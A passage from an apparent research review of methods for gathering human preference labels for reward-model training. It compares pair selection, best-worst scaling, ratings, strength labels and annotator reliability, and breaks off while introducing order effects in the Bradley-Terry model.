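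The size of the saving is unclear. The paper gives Swiss InfoGain's budget as about 550 pairs in one experiment and fewer than 2,500 on average in the other, and the headline saving of 86% over random pairs matches the larger number. The Bradley-Terry baseline may also be weaker than it should be, because its fit starts from equal scores and stops after 20 small steps, which is probably too early when each item has only 11 comparisons.

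For chatbot responses, the bigger problem is that a tournament needs a large pool of items to compare. The four responses to our antidepressant question form only six pairs, so few are left to schedule after a round or two. The method seems better suited to a site like Arena, which ranks a fixed list of chatbots. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos present it as a way of assembling comparisons before training, and they did not train a reward model.

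Working in rounds also takes time, because each round has to finish before the next can start. If every round pairs all 100 items once, 550 comparisons take 11 rounds. With the weekly batches that Lambert describes, collection would take 11 weeks, longer than his example of a small contract.

### Choosing which prompts to send

A developer with many prompts and a short list of responses to each can instead choose which lists to send to annotators. In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues propose Dope (D-optimal preference elicitation), a method for choosing the lists.

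Dope represents each response as a vector of *d* numbers and assumes that its utility is a weighted sum of them. The aim is to learn the weights. Choices depend only on differences in utility, so what an annotator's ranking can teach depends on the differences between the vectors in the list. Dope gives each list *i* a probability π(*i*) of being sent, and chooses the probabilities that maximise

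log det *V*, where *V* = the sum over all lists of π(*i*) × (the sum of *zz*ᵀ over every pair of responses in list *i*)

Here *z* is the difference between the vectors of two responses. The determinant, det *V*, is large when the differences are large and point in many directions. The developer then draws lists according to these probabilities, collects a ranking of each and fits the weights. Since the calculation doesn't use the annotators' rankings, the developer can choose every list in advance, and annotators never have to wait for an earlier round to finish.

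Random selection can be wasteful, as an example adapted from the paper shows. Suppose only one prompt in 2,000 concerns stopping a medicine, and only its responses reveal how much annotators value medical caution. Random selection would send that prompt once in every 2,000 questions on average. Dope would send it often, because the determinant is zero if the lists contain no information about one of the weights. Mukherjee and colleagues also prove that the best plan never needs more than *d*(*d* + 1)/2 different lists. With 36 numbers per response, that is at most 666 lists, however many prompts the developer has.

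The experiments measured accuracy by the number of pairs that the fitted weights put in the wrong order, averaged over 100 runs. On 2,000 questions from an Anthropic dataset with two responses each, Dope needed 300 judgements to match what the closest alternatives achieved with 1,000. On 2,000 questions from Nectar, a dataset of ranked answers from several chatbots, it needed 150 rankings of five responses to match what the closest alternative achieved with 500 judgements. The reduction was smaller on artificial data, where Dope needed 60 rankings instead of 100.

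Mukherjee and colleagues simulated the annotators' answers. They estimated weights from the preferences already in the two datasets, then used those weights to generate new rankings, picking each item in turn from the top down with Luce's formula. The vectors contained 36 or 100 numbers, whereas a reward model may have billions of parameters and learns its own representation of a text. They left a test on a real reward model to future work. Their results also don't show that longer lists are better than pairs, because the closest competing method on Nectar both split each list into pairs and chose its questions by a different rule, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

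### How different should two responses be?

Swiss InfoGain prioritises pairs with an uncertain outcome. Dope prioritises responses that differ a lot, regardless of how predictable the choice between them is. Very different responses often produce predictable choices, so a pair that Dope ranks high can rank low under Swiss InfoGain.

Both considerations matter when a network has to learn from features of the text. Suppose a reward model needs to learn only one weight, *w*, for how much annotators value warnings about risk. If one response contains *z* more units of warning than the other, its probability of winning under the Bradley-Terry model is *p*, the logistic function of *wz*. The Fisher information from one comparison, a standard measure of how precisely data can determine a parameter, is *p*(1 − *p*)*z*².

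If *w* is 1 and the responses differ by 0.5 in their amount of warning, the outcome is very uncertain, but the comparison supplies only 0.06 units of information because the responses are so similar. A difference of 6 supplies 0.09 units because the outcome is almost certain. Information peaks at 0.44 units when the difference is about 2.4 and the better response wins 92% of the time. When each item in a pool has its own score, the factor *z*² disappears and an even match is the most informative. A rule that works well for ranking chatbots could therefore choose pairs that are too similar for training a reward model.

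Sun and colleagues ran the most direct test of this. They generated ten responses to each prompt and scored them with an existing reward model, which acted as the annotator. The training pair was the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in one condition and the two in the middle in the other. The simulated annotator made errors more often when the scores were close.

To evaluate a reward model trained on these pairs, Sun and colleagues had a language model write 500 responses to a new prompt. The reward model being tested picked one, and the original reward model scored the pick. Reward models trained on the middle pairs often failed to find better responses, a problem that training on the extremes largely avoided. The gap between two randomly chosen responses was, on average, about as small as the gap between the middle two, so the usual practice of drawing two responses at random may often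 produce pairs from which a reward model learns little.

The best and worst of the ten responses have two advantages as a pair in this experiment, because their texts differ more and the simulated annotator labels them more accurately. The experiment doesn't separate these effects. The result also conflicts somewhat with the theory in the same paper, where the bound on errors in estimated reward differences becomes very loose when one response is almost certain to win. The Fisher information calculation suggests a way to reconcile the two. A pair can be too close or too lopsided to be informative, and the best and worst of ten may not have been lopsided enough for this to matter.

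Sun and colleagues note that a developer would already need a reward model to use either condition in practice. A best-worst question has annotators pick out the extremes instead. If scores followed a bell curve, the best and worst of four responses would on average be 1.8 times as far apart as two random responses, and the best and worst of ten would be 2.7 times as far apart.

But an annotator would have to read all ten responses to find that one pair, and the same ten could make five random pairs. The experiment compares kinds of pairs without holding the amount of reading equal, so it doesn't show which is the better use of an annotator's time.

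Another way to get larger differences is to compare responses to different prompts. Sun and colleagues found that this produced substantially better reward models than comparing responses to the same prompt. The advantage was greatest when responses to the same prompt were similar, and shrank when they were diverse.

It is less clear that comparing responses to different prompts would work with people. A reward model can score a warning about antidepressants and a recipe for soup on one scale, so its scores can always be used to pick a winner. An annotator asked which response is better might reasonably be unsure what "better" means. The usual comparisons between responses to the same prompt also leave an unknown constant in the scores for each prompt, so the existing reward model's scores may not be comparable between prompts.

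### More labels or better labels

For a given kind of pair, a developer can spend money on more judgements or on more careful ones. Sun and colleagues varied the number of comparisons from 5,000 to 40,000 and the error rate from about 5% to 38%, a range they consider realistic for human annotators. They carried out over 12,000 training runs, using six language models and prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. An existing reward model again supplied all the labels, with errors added using a version of the Bradley-Terry formula.

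Sun and colleagues also tried a simpler alternative to the Bradley-Terry reward model, which learns from the difference between the two scores in a pair. They ignored the pairing and trained an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response had won or lost, then used its output, before conversion to a probability, as the reward. They argue that this is enough because a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, not predict how often annotators would choose each one.

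When fewer than about 10% of labels were wrong, the Bradley-Terry models did better than the classifiers. As errors became more frequent, the classifiers' performance fell less, and they overtook the Bradley-Terry models. The classifiers also did better at each number of comparisons when the researchers held the simulated annotator's reliability constant. So the best training method depended on how accurate the labels were, even though the labels came from a formula close to Bradley-Terry.

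This complicates comparisons between question formats. If best-worst questions produced more information but also more errors, a loss function suited to clean pairwise labels might make the best-worst data look worse than it was. Sun and colleagues didn't test best-worst questions, so we can't tell from their error rates whether picking from four responses would lead to more mistakes. That depends on how people handle the task, so the relevant evidence is in the experiments with annotators.

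### Keeping a ranking together

When an annotator judges more than two responses at once, the developer can choose how to use the judgment. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine responses to a prompt, then converted each ranking into every pair it contained. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs.

Shuffling all these pairs into one dataset made the reward model overfit, meaning it learned details of the training examples that didn't help with new ones. In a ranking of nine, each response appears in eight pairs, so a single pass through the data trained the model on the same text eight times. Ouyang and colleagues instead kept all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch, so the model processed each response once and learned from all its comparisons together. They also divided each ranking's total loss by its number of pairs, so that a ranking of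 nine didn't count six times as much as a ranking of four.

This was an early case showing in practice that it is a mistake to treat linked pairs as independent evidence. The same mistake can be made with the five pairs from a best-worst answer on four responses.

Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, tested training on a whole ranking without splitting it. They generated several responses to prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset and had a reward model rank the responses. They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta, with versions of DPO based on different choice models. One version uses Luce's formula. For "best and second best of five", it multiplies the probability of choosing the best from five by the probability of choosing the second best from the remaining four.

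Another version uses the Mallows-RMJ model, which depends only on the order of the responses. With two responses, the better one wins with the same probability whether it is slightly or vastly better, though that probability can vary between prompts.

The table shows the percentage of each trained chatbot's answers that the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, preferred to a reference answer. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are public sets of test prompts. The length-controlled column adjusts for judges' tendency to favour longer answers.

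| Training data and choice model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | UltraFeedback test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24.8 | 24.4 | 23.6 | 42.5 |
| Pairs, ordinary DPO | 41.2 | 40.2 | 32.6 | 62.4 |
| Top two of five, split into pairs for DPO | 33.0 | 38.5 | 29.6 | 52.0 |
| Best of five, Luce | 41.3 | 48.1 | 35.6 | 64.6 |
| Top two of five, Luce | 40.1 | 47.7 | 35.8 | 64.0 |
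| Pairs, Mallows-RMJ | 39.3 | 48.7 | 36.5 | 66.3 |
| Best of five, Mallows-RMJ | 39.2 | 51.2 | 36.3 | 67.6 |
| Top two of five, Mallows-RMJ | 42.0 | 53.0 | 37.2 | 68.9 |

The clearest comparison is between the two chatbots trained on rankings of the top two of five responses, one with Luce's formula and the other with its pairwise version. Splitting the rankings into pairs gave worse results on all four measures, by between 6 and 12 percentage points. It also did worse than ordinary DPO. Each ranking implies seven pairs, so the additional pairs made the results worse when the training treated them as separate evidence.

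The advantage of larger sets is less certain. Mallows-RMJ scored 48.7% on AlpacaEval 2 using pairs alone, compared with 40.2% for ordinary DPO, and using the top two of five responses added another 4.3 points. About two thirds of the total improvement therefore came from changing the choice model. After adjustment for length, the best Mallows-RMJ result was less than one point above ordinary DPO, which suggests that longer answers account for much of the gain on that benchmark.

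Tang and Feng also varied the number of positions ranked. With Mallows-RMJ and sets of five, ranking the top two, three or four responses gave AlpacaEval 2 scores of 53.0%, 52.6% and 51.1%. They suggest that a longer ranking adds noise because the weaker candidates are hard to tell apart. That would favour best-worst questions, which skip the middle of the set, but the standard errors are about 1.7 points, so the decline may be chance. A reward model did the ranking, so the experiment did not measure how difficult people would find it. People judging sets of five would have to read two and a half times as many responses per prompt as those judging pairs.

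The experiment has no best-worst condition, since every ranking starts at the top and works down. Adapting Luce's formula would be easy, though. If *r* is the score the network gives a response, *b* the response chosen as best and *w* the response chosen as worst, the sequential model gives the loss

−log[exp(*r*(*b*)) / sum of exp(*r*)] − log[exp(−*r*(*w*)) / sum of exp(−*r*)]

The first sum covers all the responses, and the second leaves out *b*. Training with this loss would use the whole answer without treating it as five independent comparisons.

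Neither Ouyang and colleagues nor Tang and Feng tried it. According to Tang and Feng, many academic studies already have a reward model score several responses, then train only on the highest and lowest. This resembles best-worst scaling, but it keeps only one pair and discards the comparisons with the responses in between.

### What strength adds to a choice

Besides using larger sets, researchers can get more information from each reading by recording how strongly the annotator prefers the winner. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) studied this with human labels. Annotators hired through Scale AI rated two responses to each prompt on a five-point scale, then said which one was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could also reject both, but could not declare a tie. At least three annotators judged most pairs.

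Annotators' preferences largely agreed with their helpfulness ratings, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference and the difference in ratings. But when two responses had the same rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, a difference that the five-point scale had hidden. The preferences were not fully independent of the ratings, because the same people had just rated both responses.

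Wang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on each kind of label and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model picks the better of two responses. The best model trained on ratings scored 93.0. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on the comparisons scored 91.5, and one that also used the strength of each preference scored 92.7. To account for strength, the researchers multiplied the loss for each pair by 1, 2 or 3, which works roughly like repeating the clearer examples.

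Using the same strength labels to make the network separate the two scores by a wider margin when the preference was stronger gave no improvement. The network scored 91.5, the same as when strength was ignored. When Wang and colleagues trained chatbots directly with DPO, multiplying the loss by strength also made hardly any difference, moving the Arena-Hard score from 52.8 to 52.9. Whether strength labels help depends on how the developer uses them.

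Combining formats gave the best results. A reward model trained on ratings and then on strength-weighted comparisons scored 93.7, and a further adjustment to its parameters raised this to 94.1. This fits the finding that ratings and comparisons disagree in informative ways. It also means that a developer who replaced pairwise questions with best-worst questions might lose useful information by dropping strength labels, because a best-worst answer on four responses shows which two are furthest apart but not whether the gap is large.

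The training data also excluded many of the hard cases, so the results mostly concern pairs on which people could agree. Wang and colleagues removed 10% of tasks because annotators' answers were too far apart, and they didn't train the comparison models on another 22% of pairs, whose average preference rounded to zero.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a developer discards detail and disagreement in people's ratings. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five chatbot responses about gender-related topics, giving 27,375 ratings in total. They judged each response on toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities, using a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

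The researchers turned the five-level toxicity ratings into training data and used DPO to fine-tune seven language models. They did the same with two coarser versions of the ratings, one with three levels and one with only "agree" and "disagree". GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the fine-tuned models' output. Its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time in a check. Toxicity scores fell by 0.242 with five levels, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two.

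The reduction was about 22% larger for the five-point scale than for the binary one. All the participants used the five-point scale, and the researchers merged its levels afterwards to create the binary version, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of asking different questions. The binary version also left out neutral answers, so it contained fewer ratings. The result supports keeping detail that annotators have already provided. Ali and colleagues never asked participants to choose between two responses, so their result doesn't show whether a five-point rating is better than a pairwise or best-worst question.

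Their test of disagreement is more relevant to choices of every format. Participants gave different ratings to the same response in about 85% of cases. The reductions in toxicity depended heavily on what the researchers did with these differences:

| How the ratings were combined | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Use the majority's rating | 0.158 |
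| Use the first participant's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous responses | 0.039 |

Part of this could be due to the amount of data. Keeping every rating gives about three times as many examples as keeping one per response, and requiring unanimity would remove most of the data. But averaging also leaves one label per response, and it did nearly as well as keeping every rating and much better than a majority vote. An average preserves some of the minority's opinion, which a majority vote removes, so Ali and colleagues have reasonable grounds for treating disagreement as information. Wang and colleagues left out the pairs with the most disagreement and did not test how their reward models would have performed with those pairs included.

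Both studies required annotators to use a graded scale. Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, tried to infer preference strength from how long annotators take to make an ordinary pairwise choice. People tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger, but raw times are a poor guide because they also depend on the annotator's speed and the length of the text. ResponseRank therefore compares times only within groups of similar judgements, such as those from one annotator.

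Within each group, the method ranks the comparisons from fastest to slowest. It then uses Luce's formula for rankings, with the comparisons as the items, to train the reward model to assign larger score differences to faster choices. Every ranking ends with an extra item fixed at zero, which also trains the model to score the preferred response in each pair above the rejected one. If a group contains only one comparison, the loss is exactly the Bradley-Terry loss, so a developer can combine judgements with and without usable response times.

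In simulations, ResponseRank predicted choices as well as an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with 61% to 83% as much data. The improvement disappeared when Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled the response times, which shows that it came from the response times.

The simulated annotators had true utilities, and their response times came from formulas in which larger differences in utility led to faster choices. In the test with language models, the researchers measured strength of preference by agreement between annotators instead of response times. With real chatbot responses, annotators spend much of the time before a click reading, and someone who stops halfway through a long answer might look very sure of their choice.

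## Experiments with annotators on reliability and time

Simulated annotators don't skim, get tired or forget the first answer while reading the fourth. Testing best-worst questions in practice would require showing real people the same chatbot responses in pairs and in best-worst questions, then comparing the consistency of their answers and the time they took. Searches of preprint servers, the medical database PubMed and the wider web found no study that did this for helpfulness or harmfulness. The evidence from annotators is therefore indirect, and much of it compares best-worst questions with ratings rather than with pairs, which is the comparison a developer who already collects pairs needs.

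### The closest comparison

Popp and colleagues, at the German research organisation Fraunhofer, tested both formats on text from language models. They gave four models a short passage from their intranet and asked each one why listening tests are conducted. From each model's 20 answers they kept a good one and a bad one, which made eight texts. Twenty people then judged the texts under supervision, in four groups of five that each used a different method. One group compared pairs, one picked the best and worst of four texts, one rated each text on a five-point scale, and one said whether each text met each criterion.

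The group that compared pairs took 61 minutes on average and the best-worst group took 38, but these times aren't directly comparable because the groups did different tasks. The pairs group judged all 28 possible pairs on ten criteria, such as correctness and fluency, so each person made 280 judgements. The best-worst group answered 28 questions, 14 about honesty and 14 about comprehensibility. A page with one pair and ten questions took about 132 seconds, and a page with four texts and one best-worst question took about 82.

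The design could have given a fair comparison if both groups had judged only one criterion. The 28 pairs contain 56 texts, counting repeats, and so do 14 sets of four, so the amount of reading would have been equal and any difference in time would have come from making the choices. Popp and colleagues suggest that the best-worst task felt less demanding because it used only two of the ten criteria.

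The two formats also produced somewhat different rankings. Popp and colleagues measured their agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Across the eight texts, most methods had correlations above 0.5 with each other. For comprehensibility, however, the best-worst ranking had no correlation above 0.5 with any of the others.

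When they averaged across the texts to rank the four models, they found no correlation between the pairwise and best-worst results. This is hard to reconcile with the overall rankings they describe, which both put GPT-4 first and Mistral last and differ only in the order of the middle two models. Those rankings would give a tau of 0.67. With four models, reversing the order of one pair changes tau by 0.33, so this result is weak evidence either way.

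To check validity, Popp and colleagues compared each ranking with the texts' similarity to a reference answer. All four methods produced rankings that matched the similarity scores well, and best-worst scaling did slightly better than pairwise comparison. But the researchers had used the same scores to pick each model's bad text, so part of the match came from how they chose the texts.

Participants' comments suggest that the formats are difficult in different ways. Three of the five people comparing pairs found the work tedious or exhausting, and some started skimming. The best-worst group complained less about repetition and more about having to decide which texts were best and worst.

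Popp and colleagues estimated that a properly powered comparison of the eight texts would need 187 people and €2,297 with pairs, or 153 people and €1,170 with best-worst questions. Most of the cost difference comes from the pair sessions, which were longer because people judged extra criteria. Ratings would need only 13 people and €69. These estimates are very rough because only five people tested each method. The study did not measure the reliability of any method.

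### Agreement, reliability and time

Claims that one format is "more reliable" can refer to different measurements. Agreement between annotators is how often two people give the same answer to the same question. Researchers usually correct it for chance with Cohen's kappa, which is

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two people who answer at random agree on half of all pairwise comparisons, but on only one in 12 best-worst questions with four items. Raw agreement percentages from the two formats therefore aren't comparable. After correcting for chance, agreement on 70% of pairs and agreement on 45% of best-worst questions both give a kappa of 0.40.

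Split-half reliability is the correlation between scores computed from two random halves of the judgements. It rises with the number of judgements behind each score. If single judgements by two people have a correlation of *r*, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts the correlation between two averages of *k* judgements each:

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

When *r* is 0.3, averages of ten judgements have a correlation of 0.81, so enough annotators can produce very stable scores even if they agree only weakly. A developer who collects one judgement per response doesn't get this benefit. Neither measure shows whether the scores are right, since annotators who all favour long answers will agree with each other.

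Time per usable judgement is the annotators' total time divided by the number of judgements that the developer keeps. If a comparison takes 80 seconds and the developer discards a fifth of the answers as ties or failed checks, each usable judgement takes 100 seconds. A best-worst answer on four responses orders five pairs, so a comparison of formats also has to account for this difference. None of the experiments here reports this measure for pairs and best-worst questions on a comparable basis.

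### Best-worst questions against ratings

Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared rating scales with best-worst scaling in an experiment that researchers often cite in favour of best-worst scaling. Annotators judged how positive or negative 3,207 English terms were. Of these, 1,621 were single words and the rest were short phrases containing words such as "not", "might" or "very". For the rating method, 20 people scored each term from −4 to 4. For the best-worst method, ten people judged each of 6,414 sets of four terms, picking the most positive and the most negative. Each method produced about 64,000 annotations.

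Split-half reliability was slightly higher for best-worst scaling (0.98) than for ratings (0.95), but best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30% as many annotations. The gap was much wider for positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", where reliability was 0.79 with best-worst scaling and 0.17 with ratings. When the same person rated a term twice, minutes or days apart, the two ratings differed 37% of the time.

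The 70% saving depends on what counts as one annotation. Kiritchenko and Mohammad counted a rating of one term and a best-worst answer about four terms as one annotation each. Reaching a reliability of 0.95 took ten ratings per term, so people read each term ten times. With best-worst scaling it took only three answers per term, but each answer covered four terms, so people read each term 12 times, or 20% more. The extra reading hardly matters for sentiment terms, which take almost no time to read, but it would matter a great deal for chatbot responses.

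Split-half reliability may also slightly overstate how reliable best-worst scaling is. Both halves of the data came from the same sets of four, so a term that happened to appear with very positive terms would score too low in both halves, and the correlation between them would not reveal the error. With all the data, scores from the two methods had a correlation of 0.93, so any such distortion was probably modest.

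Agreement on individual best-worst answers is much lower than 0.98. In *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025), two pairs of people judged sets of four historical texts. The two pairs' kappas were 0.56 and 0.51 for the best text and 0.62 and 0.65 for the worst. When both picks had to match, kappa fell to about 0.40. A developer who collects one answer per set would train on data of roughly this quality, rather than on scores averaged over dozens of answers.

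Another way to measure reliability is to have the same person repeat the same task. *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions* (Burton, Burton and colleagues, 2019) compared ratings with best-worst choices, using photographs of faces. In the first of three studies, 389 people judged the attractiveness of 30 faces, rating each one from 1 to 9 and also picking the most and least attractive from 30 sets of five. The scores from the two formats, averaged over all participants, had a correlation of 0.99.

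The participants then ranked six groups of three faces. In all six groups, their own best-worst scores predicted these rankings better than their ratings did. Burton and colleagues acknowledge that this could be because ranking is more like answering a best-worst question than giving a rating. They ran two further studies that avoided this problem by having people repeat the same task at least three days later.

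In the second study, 166 people used each format to judge how distinctive the faces were. The average correlation between a person's first and second scores was 0.66 with best-worst questions and 0.53 with ratings. In the third study, 95 people judged trustworthiness using best-worst questions and 107 using ratings, and the correlations were 0.76 and 0.63, respectively.

The best-worst format was also more reliable for group averages, though by a smaller margin. Burton and colleagues used Cronbach's alpha, which predicts how well the average scores from one group of raters would match those from another group of the same size. With eight raters, alpha for distinctiveness was 0.70 with best-worst questions and 0.66 with ratings. With 50 raters, it was 0.95 with best-worst questions and 0.93 with ratings.

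People answered the same number of questions in each format but saw the faces very different numbers of times:

| What people judged | Format | Times each item was shown | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of terms (all annotators in one half) | Rating | 10 | 0.95 |
| | Best and worst of four | 12 | 0.95 |
| Distinctiveness of faces (one person, one session) | Rating | 1 | 0.53 |
| | Best and worst of five | 5 | 0.66 |
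| Trustworthiness of faces (one person, one session) | Rating | 1 | 0.63 |
| | Best and worst of six | 6 | 0.76 |

The sentiment figures are split-half reliabilities, while those for faces are correlations between two sessions.

Comparing a single rating of each face with a best-worst score based on five or six appearances favors best-worst scaling. By the Spearman-Brown formula, rating each face twice and averaging would raise the reliability of ratings from 0.53 to 0.69 and from 0.63 to 0.77, slightly above the best-worst figures. This estimate is optimistic, because people may remember and repeat their first rating. Even so, the advantage of best-worst scaling in these studies could come largely from showing each face more often. That takes little extra time with faces, which people can judge at a glance.

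Burton and colleagues also argue that best-worst scaling needs far fewer questions than pairwise comparison. Comparing 50 faces in every possible pair takes 1,225 questions, while their best-worst design would take 50, each showing five faces. But researchers don't have to collect every pair. A fairer comparison would be with 125 pairs, which show as many faces as 50 sets of five (250, counting repeats). Participants in the first study also chose between pairs of the same faces, but Burton and colleagues collected those choices for a separate project and did not analyse them in the paper.

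### When a slider is good enough

The experiment in *Baby Bear* started from the assumption that best-worst scaling gives good rankings and asked whether a cheaper method could reproduce them. The researchers used Amazon product reviews, which are longer than Kiritchenko and Mohammad's phrases, and sorted them with a procedure they call iterated best-worst scaling:

1. Show an annotator four reviews and record the most positive and the most negative.
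2. Show those two with two new reviews and ask for the most positive and most negative again.
3. Repeat until every review has a place in a top, middle or bottom group.
4. Sort each group in the same way. Three rounds give 27 ordered groups.

The researchers collected about 4,000 annotations this way, with one person answering each question. They also tested six forms of direct rating on 100 of the reviews, with ten people rating each review in each form. The forms used a seven-point scale, a slider or a blank line to click on, with either one question or separate questions for positive and negative feelings.

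The slider with a single question did best overall. Its intraclass correlation, a measure of how consistently different people rate the same item, was 0.74 for a single annotator, compared with 0.74 for the seven-point scale and 0.64 for the blank line. The slider's average scores correlated at 0.88 with the reviewers' star ratings, again level with the seven-point scale. The slider was also the quickest of the six for rating a batch of five reviews. With only one annotation per review, its scores matched the iterated best-worst ranking better than the other types of rating did.

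One study concluded that a slider gives similar results to iterated best-worst scaling with much less annotation effort. In each round of the best-worst procedure, annotators place only two new reviews in most questions, so they read roughly twice as many texts as there are reviews. Three rounds take about six readings per review, compared with one for a slider. But the experiment is weak evidence about which format is more accurate, because the researchers used the best-worst ranking as the standard. They also did not test pairwise questions.

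*Baby Bear* reports split-half reliability and cites Kiritchenko and Mohammad for the method, but each of its halves has only one annotation per review. Kiritchenko and Mohammad's halves had up to ten ratings of each term. The *Baby Bear* figure is therefore closer to agreement between two people, and comparing it with 0.95 or 0.98 would be misleading.

The slider worked well for the sentiment of product reviews but much worse for the quality of conversational replies, which is much closer to what reward-model annotators judge. For each of 200 short dialogues, the researchers collected 40 replies, most written by language models and the rest by people. Three people used the slider on a subset of 2,000 replies, and the correlation between annotators was only 0.3. The researchers did not try best-worst questions on the replies, so it isn't clear whether the slider caused the low agreement or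 people disagreed about what makes a good reply.

### Judging chatbot responses

*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) compared ratings with pairwise preferences on 720 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset, half from its helpfulness data and half from its harmlessness data. The annotators were 33 graduate students in computer science. Two students judged each pair in both ways, at different times. They rated each response from 1 to 5, and they said which response they preferred and whether it was a little or much better. They could also choose neither, so this was not a forced choice.

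The two formats produced similar levels of agreement:

| Measure of agreement between two annotators | Separate ratings | Pairwise preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Same preference, including "neither" | 54% | 59% |
| Weighted kappa for the preference | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Weighted kappa for the rating or strength of preference | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Strong disagreement | 9.8% | 13% |

For the first two rows, Dsouza and Kovatchev converted the ratings into preferences by comparing each student's two scores. They found no evidence for the usual argument for collecting pairs, that preferences are easier to annotate or less ambiguous. The students chose the first response 43% of the time, the second 37% and neither 20%, so random answers in those proportions would match 36% of the time. Agreement of 59% is clearly better but still leaves a lot of noise.

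Changing the format also changed people's answers. When the same student judged the same pair in both formats, the two preferences matched only 60% of the time, about as often as two different students agreed in pairwise comparisons. This fits the finding in *Peering Through Preferences* that ratings converted into preferences often conflict with direct comparisons.

The pairs that caused strong disagreement also differed between the formats, with an overlap of only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Developers who remove ambiguous examples to clean up their data would therefore remove mostly different examples depending on the format they used.

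Dsouza and Kovatchev gave the students no definition of "quality", to encourage personal interpretations. Professional annotators with long written instructions might agree more often, and the advantage of one format over another might also change. The experiment did not test best-worst comparisons.

Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, used a task close to best-worst comparison. Seventeen pairs of students ranked the harmfulness of three responses to each of 984 prompts chosen to provoke harmful answers. Ranking three responses gives the same information as picking the most and least harmful. The students could also mark a response as not harmful at all, which adds the zero point that comparisons usually lack.

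The study shows that people can do this task with realistic responses, but it doesn't establish how reliable their answers are. Each pair of students agreed on a single ranking, so Atil and colleagues could not calculate agreement between students. Instead, two of the researchers ranked the responses to 85 of the prompts. The rank-biased overlap between their rankings and the students' was 0.66, where 1 means identical rankings.

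That number is less impressive than it seems, because two random orderings of three items score 0.67 on average when rank-biased overlap gives every position equal weight, as Atil and colleagues intended. Students marked between 39% and 51% of each model's responses as harmless, which changes the baseline. They may well have done better than chance, but it is hard to know how much better without a figure corrected for chance.

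### When reading dominates the cost

The responses in that study had median lengths of 100 to 165 words, depending on the model, and some were over 2,000 words. With texts this long, annotators spend most of their time reading. *Top-Rank-Focused Adaptive Vote Collection for the Evaluation of Domain-Specific Semantic Models* (2020) gives two reasons for preferring pairs even with very short items. Each best-worst answer is more complicated, which is a drawback with crowdsourced workers, and the researcher has less control over which items people compare. The paper doesn't test either claim, but the first seems more serious when someone has to remember four long answers.

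*Baby Bear* cites an earlier finding that best-worst annotation takes about 4.5 times as long as assigning a category. If that compares a set of four texts with a single text, most of the extra time could be spent reading. The finding doesn't measure how the time for a set of four compares with the time for a pair, where annotators already read two texts.

In the antidepressant example, the noisy annotator's best-worst answer gave 1.10 bits of information and the pairwise answer 0.36, so a best-worst question gives more information per unit of time if it takes less than about three times as long as a pairwise one.

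Suppose each response has 135 words and the annotator reads 240 words a minute, so each response takes about 34 seconds to read. If the prompt takes 10 seconds to read and each pick takes 5, a pairwise question takes 83 seconds and a best-worst question with four responses takes 156, not quite twice as long. The annotator could spend another 98 seconds on the best-worst question before it lost its advantage, enough time to reread nearly three of the responses.

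Popp and colleagues' timings weakly support the same conclusion. Their best-worst pages took 82 seconds each, so by this calculation pairs would be more efficient only if a pair with one question took less than 27 seconds. They timed pairs with ten questions, which took 132 seconds. If each question took equally long, a pair with one question would take less than 27 seconds only if people read both texts within about 15 seconds. This is possible, since everyone saw the same eight texts repeatedly and some people skimmed, but annotators judging new responses for a reward model would have to read more.

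All of this assumes that people are as consistent with four long responses as with two, which none of these experiments tested. A fairly small drop in consistency would change the result. If comparing four responses made the annotator in the example pick B over C 68% of the time instead of 73%, and made the other choices noisier to match, a best-worst answer would give 0.72 bits instead of 1.10. A best-worst question that takes twice as long as a pairwise one would then give the same amount of information per minute.

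## How order and position change the answers

An order effect is a change in answers caused by where or when an item appears rather than by what it says. Annotators' random errors mostly cancel out over thousands of judgements, but an order effect can bias all the judgements in the same direction. For example, a developer who always put the new model's response on the left could mistake annotators' habit of clicking left for an improvement in the model.

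Order can affect pairwise and best-worst answers in four ways:

- In a pair, annotators may favour the response on the left, or the one they read first.
- In a best-worst set, they may favour certain positions, such as the top of the list.
- A best-worst question can ask for the best response first or the worst first, and the first pick may influence the second.
- Over a session, answers may drift as annotators learn the task or get tired.

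The usual precaution against position effects is counterbalancing, which means showing items equally often in each position so that the effects cancel on average.

### A Bradley-Terry model with an order term

Davidson and Beaver added order to the Bradley-Terry model in 1977. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, sets out their version for chess, where the player with the white pieces moves first and has an advantage. For two responses, with *x* in first position, the model is

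P(*x* over *y*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*) + δ)))

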